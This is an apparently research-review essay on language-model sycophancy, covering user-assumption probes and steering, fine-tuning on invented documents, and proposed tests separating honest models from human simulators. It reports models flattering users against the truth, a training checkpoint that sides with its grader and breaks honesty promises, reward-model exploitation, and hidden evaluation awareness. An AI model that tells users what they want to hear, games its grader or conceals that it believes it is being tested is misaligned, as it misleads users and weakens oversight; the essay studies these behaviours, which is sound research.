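Cheng and colleagues suspected that models validate users because the models assume users are looking for reassurance. They asked models what they assumed about the user. In the open-ended version, the model wrote down its three most likely "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each, and then replied. When one user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o's first guess was that the signs annoyed the user (0.5). Its second was that the user knew they might be in the wrong and wanted reassurance (0.3).

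The researchers used six datasets. Three concern personal matters: 3,027 requests for advice, 800 messages about conflicts between people, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters who had behaved badly. The others are trivia questions with and without a suggested answer, questions that contain a false belief about cancer, and ordinary chatbot conversations. The three smallest of the nine models couldn't keep to the required format, which left GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama models and two Qwen models, all now old.

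On the personal datasets, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the assumptions, appearing in 12 to 16 percent of outputs on average. On the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28 percent of GPT-4o's outputs and 27 percent of Gemini's, but it wasn't among the ten most common phrases for two of the other four models. "Seeking confirmation" was common on trivia questions, and the assumptions on ordinary conversations were mostly about creative writing.

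The guesses were plausible, but their ranking was only modestly informative. When annotators chose among a model's first, fifth and tenth guesses, they picked the first more than 40 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. The difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini.

In the structured version, nine statements about the user each get a score between 0 and 1. Five come from a psychological classification of support: the user wants emotional support, company, a sense of belonging, information, or practical help. The other four are that the user wants validation, wants objectivity, is right, and has more information than the model. The first seven statements describe wishes, and the last two describe how reliable the user is. None records what the user believes.

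The table gives some of the average scores.

| Query | Wants validation | Wants objectivity | Is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for advice | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Reddit post, poster in the wrong | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Trivia question alone | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Trivia, user suggests the right answer | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Trivia, user suggests a wrong answer | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Adding a guess to a trivia question roughly tripled the score for wanting validation, whether the guess was right or wrong. The scores in the last column, however, differed between right and wrong guesses. When users suggested a wrong answer, the models therefore tended to rate them as both mistaken and hoping for agreement, a situation where pleasing the user conflicts with correcting them.

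### How well an assumption predicts the reply

Cheng and colleagues graded replies from 1 to 5 for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, and compared the grades with the assumptions that preceded each reply. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.62 between assuming that the user wants emotional support and validation, and 0.47 between assuming that the user is right and accepting the user's framing.

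A correlation of 0.62 is strong for a single score, but it has at least two explanations besides the obvious one. The model wrote its scores just before its reply, and writing "emotional support: 0.85" may itself encourage a comforting answer. The researchers found that asking for the scores could make replies more sycophantic. The user's wording could also affect both the score and the reply. A message full of distress would raise the score and produce a sympathetic reply even if the network had only learned to respond to sad words with kind ones.

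The study also applied the method to eight real transcripts from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm in chatbot conversations that fed their delusions. Each transcript had more than 500 turns. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the assumptions thought to encourage sycophancy strengthened as the conversations went on. For Llama 70B, all the scores fell, perhaps because it handles long texts less well. These models read the transcripts afterwards, so their scores reflect how the user comes across in the text. The chatbot in the original conversation may have made different assumptions.

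### Probes for assumptions, and steering with them

To look for the assumptions in the activations, Cheng and colleagues trained 63 linear probes to predict the written scores from the average activations over the user's prompt. Each probe covers one of the nine assumptions, uses activations from either Llama 70B or Llama 8B, and was trained on scores from a single model. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 70B provided scores for both sets of probes, while Llama 8B provided scores only for the probes on its own activations.

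The researchers tested how often a probe ranked a high-scoring prompt above a low-scoring one. They compared prompts only within the same dataset, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising Reddit posts. The averages were 0.81 to 0.85 on Llama 70B and 0.72 to 0.81 on Llama 8B, where guessing would give 0.5.

There is no text-only baseline to compare these results with. The results suggest that it would be high, because probes on Llama 70B predicted Gemini's scores (0.81) nearly as well as Llama 70B's own (0.85). Gemini based its scores on the text alone, so a probe that predicts them may be detecting little more than features of the text that any good reader would notice.

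In another test, the researchers added either "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" or "Assume the user is not seeking emotional support" to 300 prompts, and did the same for the other assumptions. For all but two probes, the version that stated the assumption scored significantly higher than the version that negated it. This result is harder to explain by wording, because a probe that only detected emotional vocabulary would have trouble distinguishing two sentences with nearly the same words.

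The researchers then steered the models with the probes' weights at strengths from −4 to 4, where positive values strengthen the assumption. Each assumption had seven probes across the two Llama models. The table shows how many of the seven produced a statistically significant trend in the replies as the assumption grew stronger.

| Assumption strengthened | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
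| Wants emotional support | 7 up | 7 up | none |
| Wants information | 7 down | 2 up, 1 down | 6 down |
| Wants objectivity | none | 6 up | none |
| Is right | 2 up | 1 down | 3 up |

The first two rows largely fit the hypothesis. Steering a model towards "this user wants emotional support" made its replies warmer and vaguer, while steering it towards "this user wants information" made them less comforting and more likely to challenge the premise. Steering towards "wants validation" also made replies more validating. The results for "is right" were much weaker, though that assumption had correlated with acceptance of the user's framing.

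These trends show the direction of each effect but give little information about its size. A probe would get a perfect rank correlation even if every increase in strength raised the grade by only 0.01. For framing, Cheng and colleagues describe the overall change as small. Effects were weaker and noisier on the trivia and cancer questions than on personal ones, possibly because steering can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

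Reply quality, as graded by a separate model, fell by at most about 10 percent over this range of strengths. The researchers also trained probes directly on sycophancy grades. Steering with those probes reduced sycophancy by a comparable amount, but quality could fall by more than half. The researchers take this difference as a sign that assumptions mediate sycophancy, so that changing an assumption interferes less with everything else. It could also mean that the assumption probes found cleaner directions, since most of the direct probes were less accurate.

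### Why a model might expect people to want reassurance

Cheng and colleagues propose that people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person, but that models learn from conversations between people and don't adjust for the difference. If so, a model that treats "does my outfit look OK?" as a request for reassurance interprets the question as a friend correctly would, but that isn't what the user wants from an AI.

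They tested the part about people with crowdworkers, using 50 Reddit posts and 48 questions phrased to invite reassurance, such as "This plan won't backfire, will it?" One group said what kind of support the asker was seeking. The other imagined asking an AI the question and said what kind of support they would expect. For the 48 questions, the first group chose reassurance or emotional support 94 percent of the time and the second group 58 percent. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68 and 54 percent. For plain requests for information about the same 48 situations, the two groups hardly differed.

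The groups answered different questions. Someone may want comfort without expecting it from a computer, in which case the second group's answers would understate what users want. A follow-up on 90 queries is a fairer comparison, because annotators answered the same questions about either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". They again expected more information and practical help when the message was described as one to an AI.

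On these questions, the models' average score for assuming that the user wants validation was above 0.72, which looks closer to what people expect in interactions between humans. Because this score isn't a percentage of users, the researchers also counted the prompts on which the assumptions thought to encourage sycophancy scored higher than the others, and found the same pattern.

None of this tests where the models' assumptions come from. Training on human ratings that reward agreeable replies could have led a chat model to assume that users want reassurance. Testing base models, which haven't been trained on ratings, would help identify the source. If they state the same assumptions, the conversations are the more likely source.

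### Models trained to expect exploitative users

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) show that training on documents alone can change what a model assumes about its users. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on four sets of invented news articles, research papers, forum threads and other documents about how people use AI. Each set had 12,358 documents, and all four drew on the same 1,625 scenarios. The sets differed only in the users' predominant motive: to help others, to exploit others, to advance their own legitimate goals, or just to get the task done. In one scenario, researchers ask an AI to review the literature. In the prosocial set they want to make findings accessible to others, and in the antisocial set they want to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders.

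The four trained models and the original then received 300 requests for advice. As in the earlier study, they wrote their assumptions before replying, and another model graded the replies. The table gives the share of requests for which a model's free-text assumptions mentioned a wish for validation or reassurance. It also gives the correlation between the model's score for the user wanting validation and the amount of validation in its reply.

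| Model | Mentions a wish for validation | Correlation with validation in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% | 0.31 |
| Prosocial | 10% | 0.15 |
| Self-advancing | 12% | 0.34 |
| Task only | 12% | 0.35 |
| Antisocial | 17% | −0.02 |

The link holds in four of the five models. The prosocial model's correlation of 0.15 is weak, since with 300 requests chance alone could easily produce about 0.1. Even a correlation of 0.31 means the assumption accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how validating the replies are. The 0.62 in the earlier study concerned emotional support and more varied prompts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

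In the antisocial model, the assumption that the user wants validation no longer predicts whether the model validates the user. Validation correlates instead with the assumption that the user is right, at 0.35. That correlation was already 0.28 in the original model, nearly as high as the one for wanting validation. The training therefore seems to have removed the first link and left the second about as strong as before.

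The antisocial model still describes some users as wanting validation, and does so more often than the other trained models, but it was the least sycophantic of the five on all three measures. Words for manipulation, deception or gaining an advantage appeared in its assumptions for 36 percent of requests, compared with 8 percent or less for the other four. For example, when a woman asked whether it would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate a discount on a car repair, the original model described someone who felt unappreciated, while the antisocial model described someone using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage".

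The correlation may have vanished because a model can represent a user's wish for validation without acting on it, for example when it represents the user as a manipulator. It could also have vanished because the antisocial model gave nearly everyone a similar score for wanting validation, and a score that hardly varies can't predict much.

The drop in sycophancy can't be attributed entirely to the model's view of users, because the antisocial training also changed the model's own character. On open-ended questions, its answers received an average alignment rating of 23 out of 100, compared with 84 for the original. A generally callous model would comfort people less regardless of its assumptions about what they want. Kumar and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation, that gloomy text makes a model less agreeable, because models trained on accounts of good and bad luck were at least as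 sycophantic as the original. Antisocial training also reduced validation and framing in a second model family, OLMo, but the correlations come only from Qwen3.

### The user or the tone of the reply

The causal claim rests on steering, which Kumar and colleagues describe as "demonstrating a causal relationship" between assumptions and sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues are more cautious, acknowledging that the directions they steered may capture features of language that merely accompany the assumption. Adding the "wants emotional support" direction might change the reply by changing what the model takes the user to want, or it might make the model write warmly no matter who is asking.

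Some of the results favour the second possibility. If steering changed the model's view of the user, its stated assumptions should change too, but they shifted in the expected direction for only 17 of the 27 probes on Llama 70B and 15 of the 36 on Llama 8B. "Wants information" was one of the weak cases on Llama 70B, even though steering along it reliably made the replies less validating. Written assumptions may be a poor guide to the activations, but that would also be a problem for the probes, which were trained on written assumptions.

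Steering the model toward assuming that its user wants an objective answer made its replies more hedged, which is also odd, because that assumption should make it blunter. The researchers suggest that less objectivity means more opinionated and therefore more direct replies. That is plausible, but it explains the result by the style of the reply, not by what the user wants.

Comparison with a tone direction would test whether the "wants emotional support" direction captures more than a warm tone. To get a tone direction, a researcher could write the same encyclopedia passages in a warm and a neutral voice, with no user involved, and take the difference between the average activations. They would then scale it until it raised validation as much as the "wants emotional support" direction does. The published comparison with sycophancy probes can't rule out tone, because those probes may have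 learned tone themselves. A random direction of the same size would be a useful second control, as in the work on user vectors.

The two directions then need a test in which the model's answers can't express tone. Suppose the user says that they and their sister both failed an exam, and asks the model to choose either (A) a list of mistakes or (B) a note of encouragement for each of them, answering only with letters. This works like the follow-up questions that measure revealed belief. A tone direction might favour encouragement, but should do so about equally for both people. If the assumption direction changes the letter chosen for the user much more than the one chosen for the sister, it represents something about what the user wants.

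### When a wish and a belief recommend different answers

One question that Cheng and colleagues used with crowdworkers is "Does this email sound okay? I'm worried I came off annoying." Suppose the user thinks the email probably is annoying but hopes to hear that it's fine. However the email actually reads, a model that answers from the user's wish will say it sounds fine, and a model that answers from the user's belief will say it sounds annoying.

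| | Answer from the wish | Answer from the belief | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried user, annoying email | fine | annoying | annoying |
| Worried user, good email | fine | annoying | fine |
| Confident user, annoying email | fine | fine | annoying |
| Confident user, good email | fine | fine | fine |

A researcher could test whether an assistant is answering honestly, repeating the user's belief or saying what the user wants to hear by varying the email and the user's opinion of it separately. If the user says "I'm pleased with how it came out" instead of worrying about the same email, only the answer based on the user's belief should change. Keeping the worry but substituting an email of different quality should change only the honest answer. An assistant that calls the email fine in all four combinations of email and opinion is either saying what the user wants to hear or has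 learned to be nice about emails.

A network that answers based on what the user wants only has to recognise that the question invites reassurance, which it can do without reading the email. To answer based on what the user believes, it has to infer what they concluded about their own email, which may differ from what they say and from what the network would conclude.

Most experiments on sycophancy can't distinguish a model of the user's wishes from a model of the user's beliefs, because they give the user an opinion that the user would presumably like to see confirmed. Someone who writes "I believe the answer is (B)" both believes it and hopes to be right, so either model would produce the answer (B).

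## Whether a user model does the work of a human simulator

When a user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", a human simulator has to infer almost nothing, because the user's belief is already in the prompt. Three cases of increasing difficulty help test how much of a human simulator's function a user model performs.

In the stated case, the user gives a wrong answer, as in the helium question. In the unstated case, the user gives no answer but probably holds a common misconception. For example, a parent might ask why children go wild at birthday parties. Many parents blame sugar, although controlled trials have found no such effect. If a model tells this parent "sugar" but tells a paediatrician the truth, it has adjusted its answer to a belief the parent never stated. In the uncheckable case, the user can't tell whether the answer is right, for instance when they ask whether a long program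 they can't read leaks customers' data. The vault example is also an uncheckable case, since the owner couldn't discover the theft by watching the footage.

Nearly all the experiments that change activations use the stated case. The few studies that come close to the unstated case measure only replies, and most are about political opinions. No experiment on user models covers the uncheckable case, which is the one Christiano and colleagues feared.

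### What the person has seen and knows

Probes and decoders mostly recover user attributes such as age and schooling, not what the user has seen. The visibility markers in Llama encode what someone has seen, but only for characters in stories that explicitly state what those characters see.

A simulator must also keep its own knowledge out of the simulated person's head, and many models do this badly. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as game characters. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. The model, playing this character, then tells a companion about the mirror. Each scene has a twin with a different hidden fact, which makes it possible to subtract lucky guesses:

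net use = share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact

Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. In at least 87 percent of the language scenes, ten of the models correctly reported that the character didn't understand. Net use was just as high in the scenes where they got this right.

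In the vault, a leak like this would help the owner, because a simulated owner who knew about the screen would report the theft. But relying on it would be unwise. Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested had net use of 9 points or less. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, fell from 26 to 3 points in the language scenes when it reasoned for longer. Net use also depends on format, since changing only the layout of the scene description raised Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points.

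So some current models can, when told to, answer as a less informed person would. The role-play results don't show whether an assistant does this for its user without being told to.

### Inferring the resulting belief

Models can infer what characters in short stories believe, as the test with the two painters showed. There is less evidence that they can do this for real users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 students, about 90 messages per person. They then asked two models to guess each student's political views from the conversations. GPT 4.1 Mini's guess was reasonably accurate according to 71 percent of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's according to 45 percent. The models often declined to guess, presumably because conversations about topics like statistics homework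 reveal little about a student's politics.

Guessing a person's politics is also easier than the inference a human simulator has to make. The model can match the person to a group and give the group's usual opinion. In the vault, the owner's 2 percent depends on what the owner saw in this particular footage, which the model can't infer from the owner's group. Similarly, a user's belief about the safety of their own program depends on which parts they read and which tests they ran.

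### Answering from the belief

When users stated a belief, removing a direction for that belief eliminated most of the model's shift towards it. This is evidence that something correlated with the stated opinion helps cause the shift. The same direction might carry inferred beliefs too, since stated and inferred beliefs share much of the same value slot in stories. A researcher could test this by removing the direction in conversations where the user has only hinted at a view.

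Jain and colleagues came closer to testing the unstated case. They had two models explain a possible US policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, once with a student's conversation history and once without. Students rated how close each explanation was to their own views on a four-point scale. The history alone made no significant difference. But when the model could accurately guess students' politics from their conversations, explanations were roughly a quarter to half a point closer to the students' views than when it couldn't.

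A user model that influences answers would produce this pattern. So would a language model that simply continued in the same vein after some students had talked about politics. Those conversations would make the student's political view easier to guess and the explanation more slanted, even if the guess did not influence the explanation. Removing the model's representation of that view while leaving the conversation in place would distinguish between these two possibilities.

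In another part of the study, the researchers gave models personal conflicts in which the user had behaved badly and counted the replies that found no fault with the user. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding a student's real conversations raised the rate of such replies by 12 percentage points. Adding synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the student, as a control, raised it by 9 points, so most of the 12 may have come from the extra text. Adding a written profile of the student, with an instruction to personalise, raised it by 45 points. Information about the user had a large effect when someone had already extracted it and told the model to use it, but perhaps very little when the model had to infer it from conversations.

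None of these explanations or judgements is a factual misconception. The closest evidence of factual misconceptions is still the drop in TruthfulQA scores for less educated users.

### Knowing better

The helium case easily meets this condition, because the model gives the right answer when the user stays silent. The unstated case also meets it if the model answers the paediatrician correctly. Political explanations can't meet it, because there is often no correct answer.

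When people can't check the answers, they need another way to find out what the network knows. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods, including contrast-consistent search and probes trained on easy questions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and had a character endorse one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, whereas adding extra punctuation to a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5. On politicians' statements, nearly every method sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked for factual correctness. As in the experiments with Alice, the methods often picked up opinions instead of the truth, and none handled this problem reliably.

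Christiano and colleagues suggest a more practical sign of knowledge. A system most clearly knows that its answer is wrong when it denies that an event occurred but correctly predicts the event's observable consequences. For example, a model might deny the theft but predict what the camera will show when the screen rips.

### The view that models only simulate people

Some commentators on these experiments doubt that a pretrained model could meet the fourth condition. Pretraining teaches a network to predict text that people wrote, so on this view everything inside it serves to imitate some writer or character, and it has no knowledge of its own separate from the beliefs it imitates. The closest thing to knowledge would be the pooled opinion of all writers, which the network adjusts to fit whoever is speaking. Later training might favour one helpful persona, but that persona would also be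 a simulation.

The main reply is that tracking reality helps to predict text. Suppose Noor, the barista, and everyone else in the café believe the pitcher holds oat milk when it actually holds almond milk. A model that represented only their beliefs would predict that a customer with an almond allergy drinks the coffee without harm, but the story is more likely to continue with an allergic reaction. Keeping one account of the facts and recording how each person's beliefs differ from it is also simpler than building a separate account of the world for every speaker.

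A defender can answer that the ambulance reflects what the narrator knows, and that the narrator is another person to simulate. A better test needs a fact that readers can't work out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the task is to pick which of two blog posts a man wrote. It reports that five human annotators were right about 60 percent of the time, while a pretrained model was right 80 percent of the time without human labels. A model limited to readers' opinions about the posts should have done no better than the readers. The bloggers knew their own gender, so the fact did shape the training text, but the network had learned a regularity through prediction that at least the annotators didn't know.

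Experiments on role-play also count against the strongest version of the view, in which only the current persona's beliefs exist. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B speak as Darwin and other historical figures. They used a truth probe, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1, to score false statements that these people would have accepted. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised those scores by only 0.05, although the model then identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time. The character's beliefs still had some effect, since statements the character would have accepted scored higher than equally false statements the character would have rejected.

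However, truth probes can fail during role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing personas such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the probes stopped separating true statements from false ones. A new probe did separate them, which suggests that the models still contained the information and that the older probes had learned something correlated with truth rather than truth itself.

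In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) questioned models instead of using probes. They asked about 500 cases in each of three areas, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and asked about each case in 16 ways, including probabilities, decisions and bets. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, it ranked the remaining answers correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The answers wouldn't be so predictable if they came from an entity that took on a new opinion with every change of wording, but they would be if they came from a single, consistently simulated assistant. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether such beliefs belong to the network, the persona or the particular conversation.

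These results leave room for the weaker version of the view, in which a network's stable core is pooled human opinion. The difference hardly matters for the helium question, because the pooled opinion is right and a model that abandons it for the user's opinion can still be simulating the user. It matters a great deal when people can't check the answer, because a network with nothing beyond human opinion would have no truth to translate. The blog posts show that this isn't generally the case, though someone has to check for any particular question.

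Training can also change the core. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a kind of fine-tuning known to make models broadly malicious raised the scores of false statements excusing historical atrocities by 0.28, far more than role-play did. If years of rewarding agreement had a similar effect on common misconceptions, a model would repeat those misconceptions to everyone and score them as true. It would then be mistaken, and would no longer meet the fourth condition for being a human simulator.

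### The user and the evaluator

The simulator in the 2021 argument imitates the evaluator, while a user model describes the user. The evaluator and the user are the same person when users rate their own conversations, as they did with the thumbs-up clicks used to train the GPT-4o update. Predicting what the user believes then helps to predict the rating.

A user model and a human simulator differ when a hired rater judges someone else's conversation. If the user says that the answer is hydrogen and the rater knows it is helium, a simulator of the rater will correct the user. Sycophancy on such questions is therefore evidence against a faithful simulation of the rater's beliefs, unless raters often share the user's mistake. (A rater who knows the answer might still reward agreeableness, but then the model is following the rater's preferences, not the rater's beliefs.) The opposite error is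 harder to notice. If the user is an engineer and the raters were laypeople, a simulator of the raters would tell the engineer whatever a layperson would accept. The user model would still correctly register an engineer, so a dashboard of user attributes would not reveal the error.

A network that learned during training to please users who rated it might also please users who don't, treating them as stand-ins for the evaluator. This would explain sycophancy towards the user without a separate model of the rater, but nobody has shown that it happens.

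Whether a network imitates its evaluator's mistakes depends partly on how easy they are to imitate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained large models on labels produced by smaller ones. The large models copied some of the small models' errors, but copied fewer as their own size increased. This is mildly reassuring, but pretraining hadn't given the large models practice at predicting small models. The paper warns that human errors may be easier to imitate because pretraining gives models a great deal of practice at predicting people.

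### Evidence that models represent an evaluator

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated the grader's preferences from the users' by fine-tuning copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy learned the reverse. The style each copy then used showed whose preference it followed.

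The experiment gave the user and the grader conflicting preferences because changing one preference alone produced misleading results. A model that learned only what the grader wanted tended to infer that users wanted it too. The same problem would affect any experiment that edits only the model's representation of the user, because the model may infer that the grader wants the same thing.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. In another test, the model had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to be honest. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9 percent when they described a grader that rewards honesty. For an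 early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used similar documents in their 2025 auditing study of a model trained to exploit errors in reward models. The documents described what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly. It exploited a fact about the evaluator, so a decoder asked only about the user would have been the wrong tool for finding it.

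Activations also provide evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the representation of the grader changed behaviour and lowered the training reward. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, also reports cases, found with a decoder, in which Claude Opus 4.6 took itself to be under evaluation but did not write this.

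These experiments are good evidence that some models represent an evaluator and act on that representation. But they concern what the evaluator rewards, and a human simulator needs to represent what the evaluator *believes*, for instance that the diamond is safe. Nobody can infer such a belief from a preference for one coding style.

### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the 2026 proposal to label training examples with the quality of oversight, makes the evaluator explicit. In its arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-7B saw a one-digit addition with a user's proposed answer and had to say whether the answer was right. For a wrong answer, the rewards were

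reward for rejecting it = 1

reward for accepting it = s

where s is the evaluator's suggestibility, between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. If those values are equally common, s averages 1, and a model that can't see s loses nothing on average by accepting every wrong sum. If the prompt states s, the best policy is to reject wrong sums when s is below 1 and accept them when it is above. After training, the researchers set the label to zero, a stricter evaluator than the model had ever met.

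Models trained with labels accepted 22 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 48 percent for models trained without them. Six of nine training runs responded strongly to the label, but three stayed sycophantic. When the researchers raised the stated suggestibility, the models agreed with wrong answers more often, although nothing about the user had changed.

So a model can agree with the user because of what it represents about the evaluator. The experiment can't show whether a strict label makes the model honest or makes it simulate a strict evaluator. A strict evaluator can add single digits, so an honest model and a simulator would give the same answer. Their answers would differ on a question that even the strictest available evaluator gets wrong.

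### Changing a novice into an expert

Steering is another way to look for a human simulator. If the model gives the answer it expects the user to believe, then steering its representation of the user from novice to expert should change its answer to any question on which the two would disagree.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, made the edit but didn't measure whether the answers were true. They computed an expertise direction from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Adding it made answers to professional questions harder to read, and subtracting it made them easier. Steering also changed how often Llama-3-8B recommended hiring job applicants, from 95 percent without steering to 99 percent with the direction added and 41 percent with it subtracted. The applicants weren't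 the user, so the direction seems to represent any person's competence, not just the user's.

If someone repeated this on factual questions and accuracy rose, the reason could be that the model had switched from giving the user a novice's misconceptions to giving them an expert's beliefs. It could also be that the model gives more careful answers in conversations that sound professional, because such conversations contained fewer mistakes in its training text. Experts are right on most questions, so both explanations predict the same improvement. A simulated expert, like the better-informed humans in the 2021 report, would still miss whatever experts miss.

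### An experiment with a stuck gauge

To separate the explanations, a researcher needs questions that experts get wrong *because* of their expertise. Suppose a tank can safely hold 8 bar. Its gauge shows 5, and it is hissing because a vent is working normally. An expert reads the gauge, ignores the hiss and concludes that the tank is safe, while a novice who can't interpret the gauge hears the hiss and concludes that it is unsafe. The assistant can also read a maintenance log that the user can't open. In one version of the question, the log confirms the gauge reading. In the other, it records that the gauge has been stuck since Monday and that a second sensor shows 9 bar.

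The user asks whether the tank is safe. The prompt doesn't describe the user's expertise, which the researcher sets by steering. The table gives the answer each hypothesis predicts.

| Hypothesis | Gauge works, novice | Gauge works, expert | Gauge stuck, novice | Gauge stuck, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Belief of the user | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe |
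| Belief of an expert evaluator who can't open the log | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| More careful with experts | often wrong | safe | often wrong | unsafe |

With a working gauge, the edit improves the answers both of a user simulator and of a model that takes more care with experts. With a stuck gauge, the user simulator gets worse. The two effects can be separated by measuring how much the edit changes accuracy in each version:

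shift towards the user's belief = (change with working gauge − change with stuck gauge) / 2

general gain in accuracy = (change with working gauge + change with stuck gauge) / 2

If accuracy rose from 60 to 90 percent with a working gauge and fell from 85 to 65 percent with a stuck one, the shift towards the user's belief would be 25 points and the general gain would be 5. Both would be zero for a model that simulated the evaluator. It would be right about working gauges and wrong about stuck ones, whoever the user was. A direct test would be to train two copies of the model, one on documents saying that graders can read maintenance logs and the other on documents saying that they can't.

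The situation should be reversed for half of the tanks, so that a stuck gauge shows 9 bar when the real pressure is 5, and novices assume the tank is safe because it is quiet. Without these reversed cases, a direction that only made the word "safe" more likely would look like a simulated expert. The reversed cases also expose a model that tells people what they hope to hear, since it would still answer "safe" where an expert who trusted the gauge would say "unsafe".

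A few checks would make the result easier to interpret. The researcher should compute the expertise direction from conversations unrelated to tanks and compare it with a random direction of the same size. After the edit, the researcher should also ask the model, "What does the user think about the tank?" If the answer doesn't change, the edit hasn't changed the represented belief, and an unchanged answer about safety means little. In a separate run with no user, the model should continue the log with the second sensor's next reading. If it writes a value near 9 bar, it has the information needed to answer honestly.

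The curse of knowledge could confound this design. A model that simulates the user badly might let the log's contents leak into the belief it attributes to the user and answer "unsafe", which would look like honesty. Gemma-4-31B would be a reasonable model to start with, because its weights are public and Zhang found at most 4 points of leakage in it with one format for the scene.

The stuck gauge fools the user, but anyone with the log can see the truth, so it doesn't test the case where nobody can check the model's answer. That requires a question no available person can answer well, such as whether a man or a woman wrote the blog posts. As the represented user becomes more expert, a simulator's accuracy should level off at that of the best human readers, while an honest model's should stay near 80 percent for every user. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that commercially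 trained chat models fell short of the pretrained model's full ability on this task. Simulating human readers would produce that shortfall, but so could training assistants to avoid guessing people's gender, which developers also do. A fairer test would use a question that is equally hard for people but that assistants have no reason to avoid, such as which of two posts was written first.
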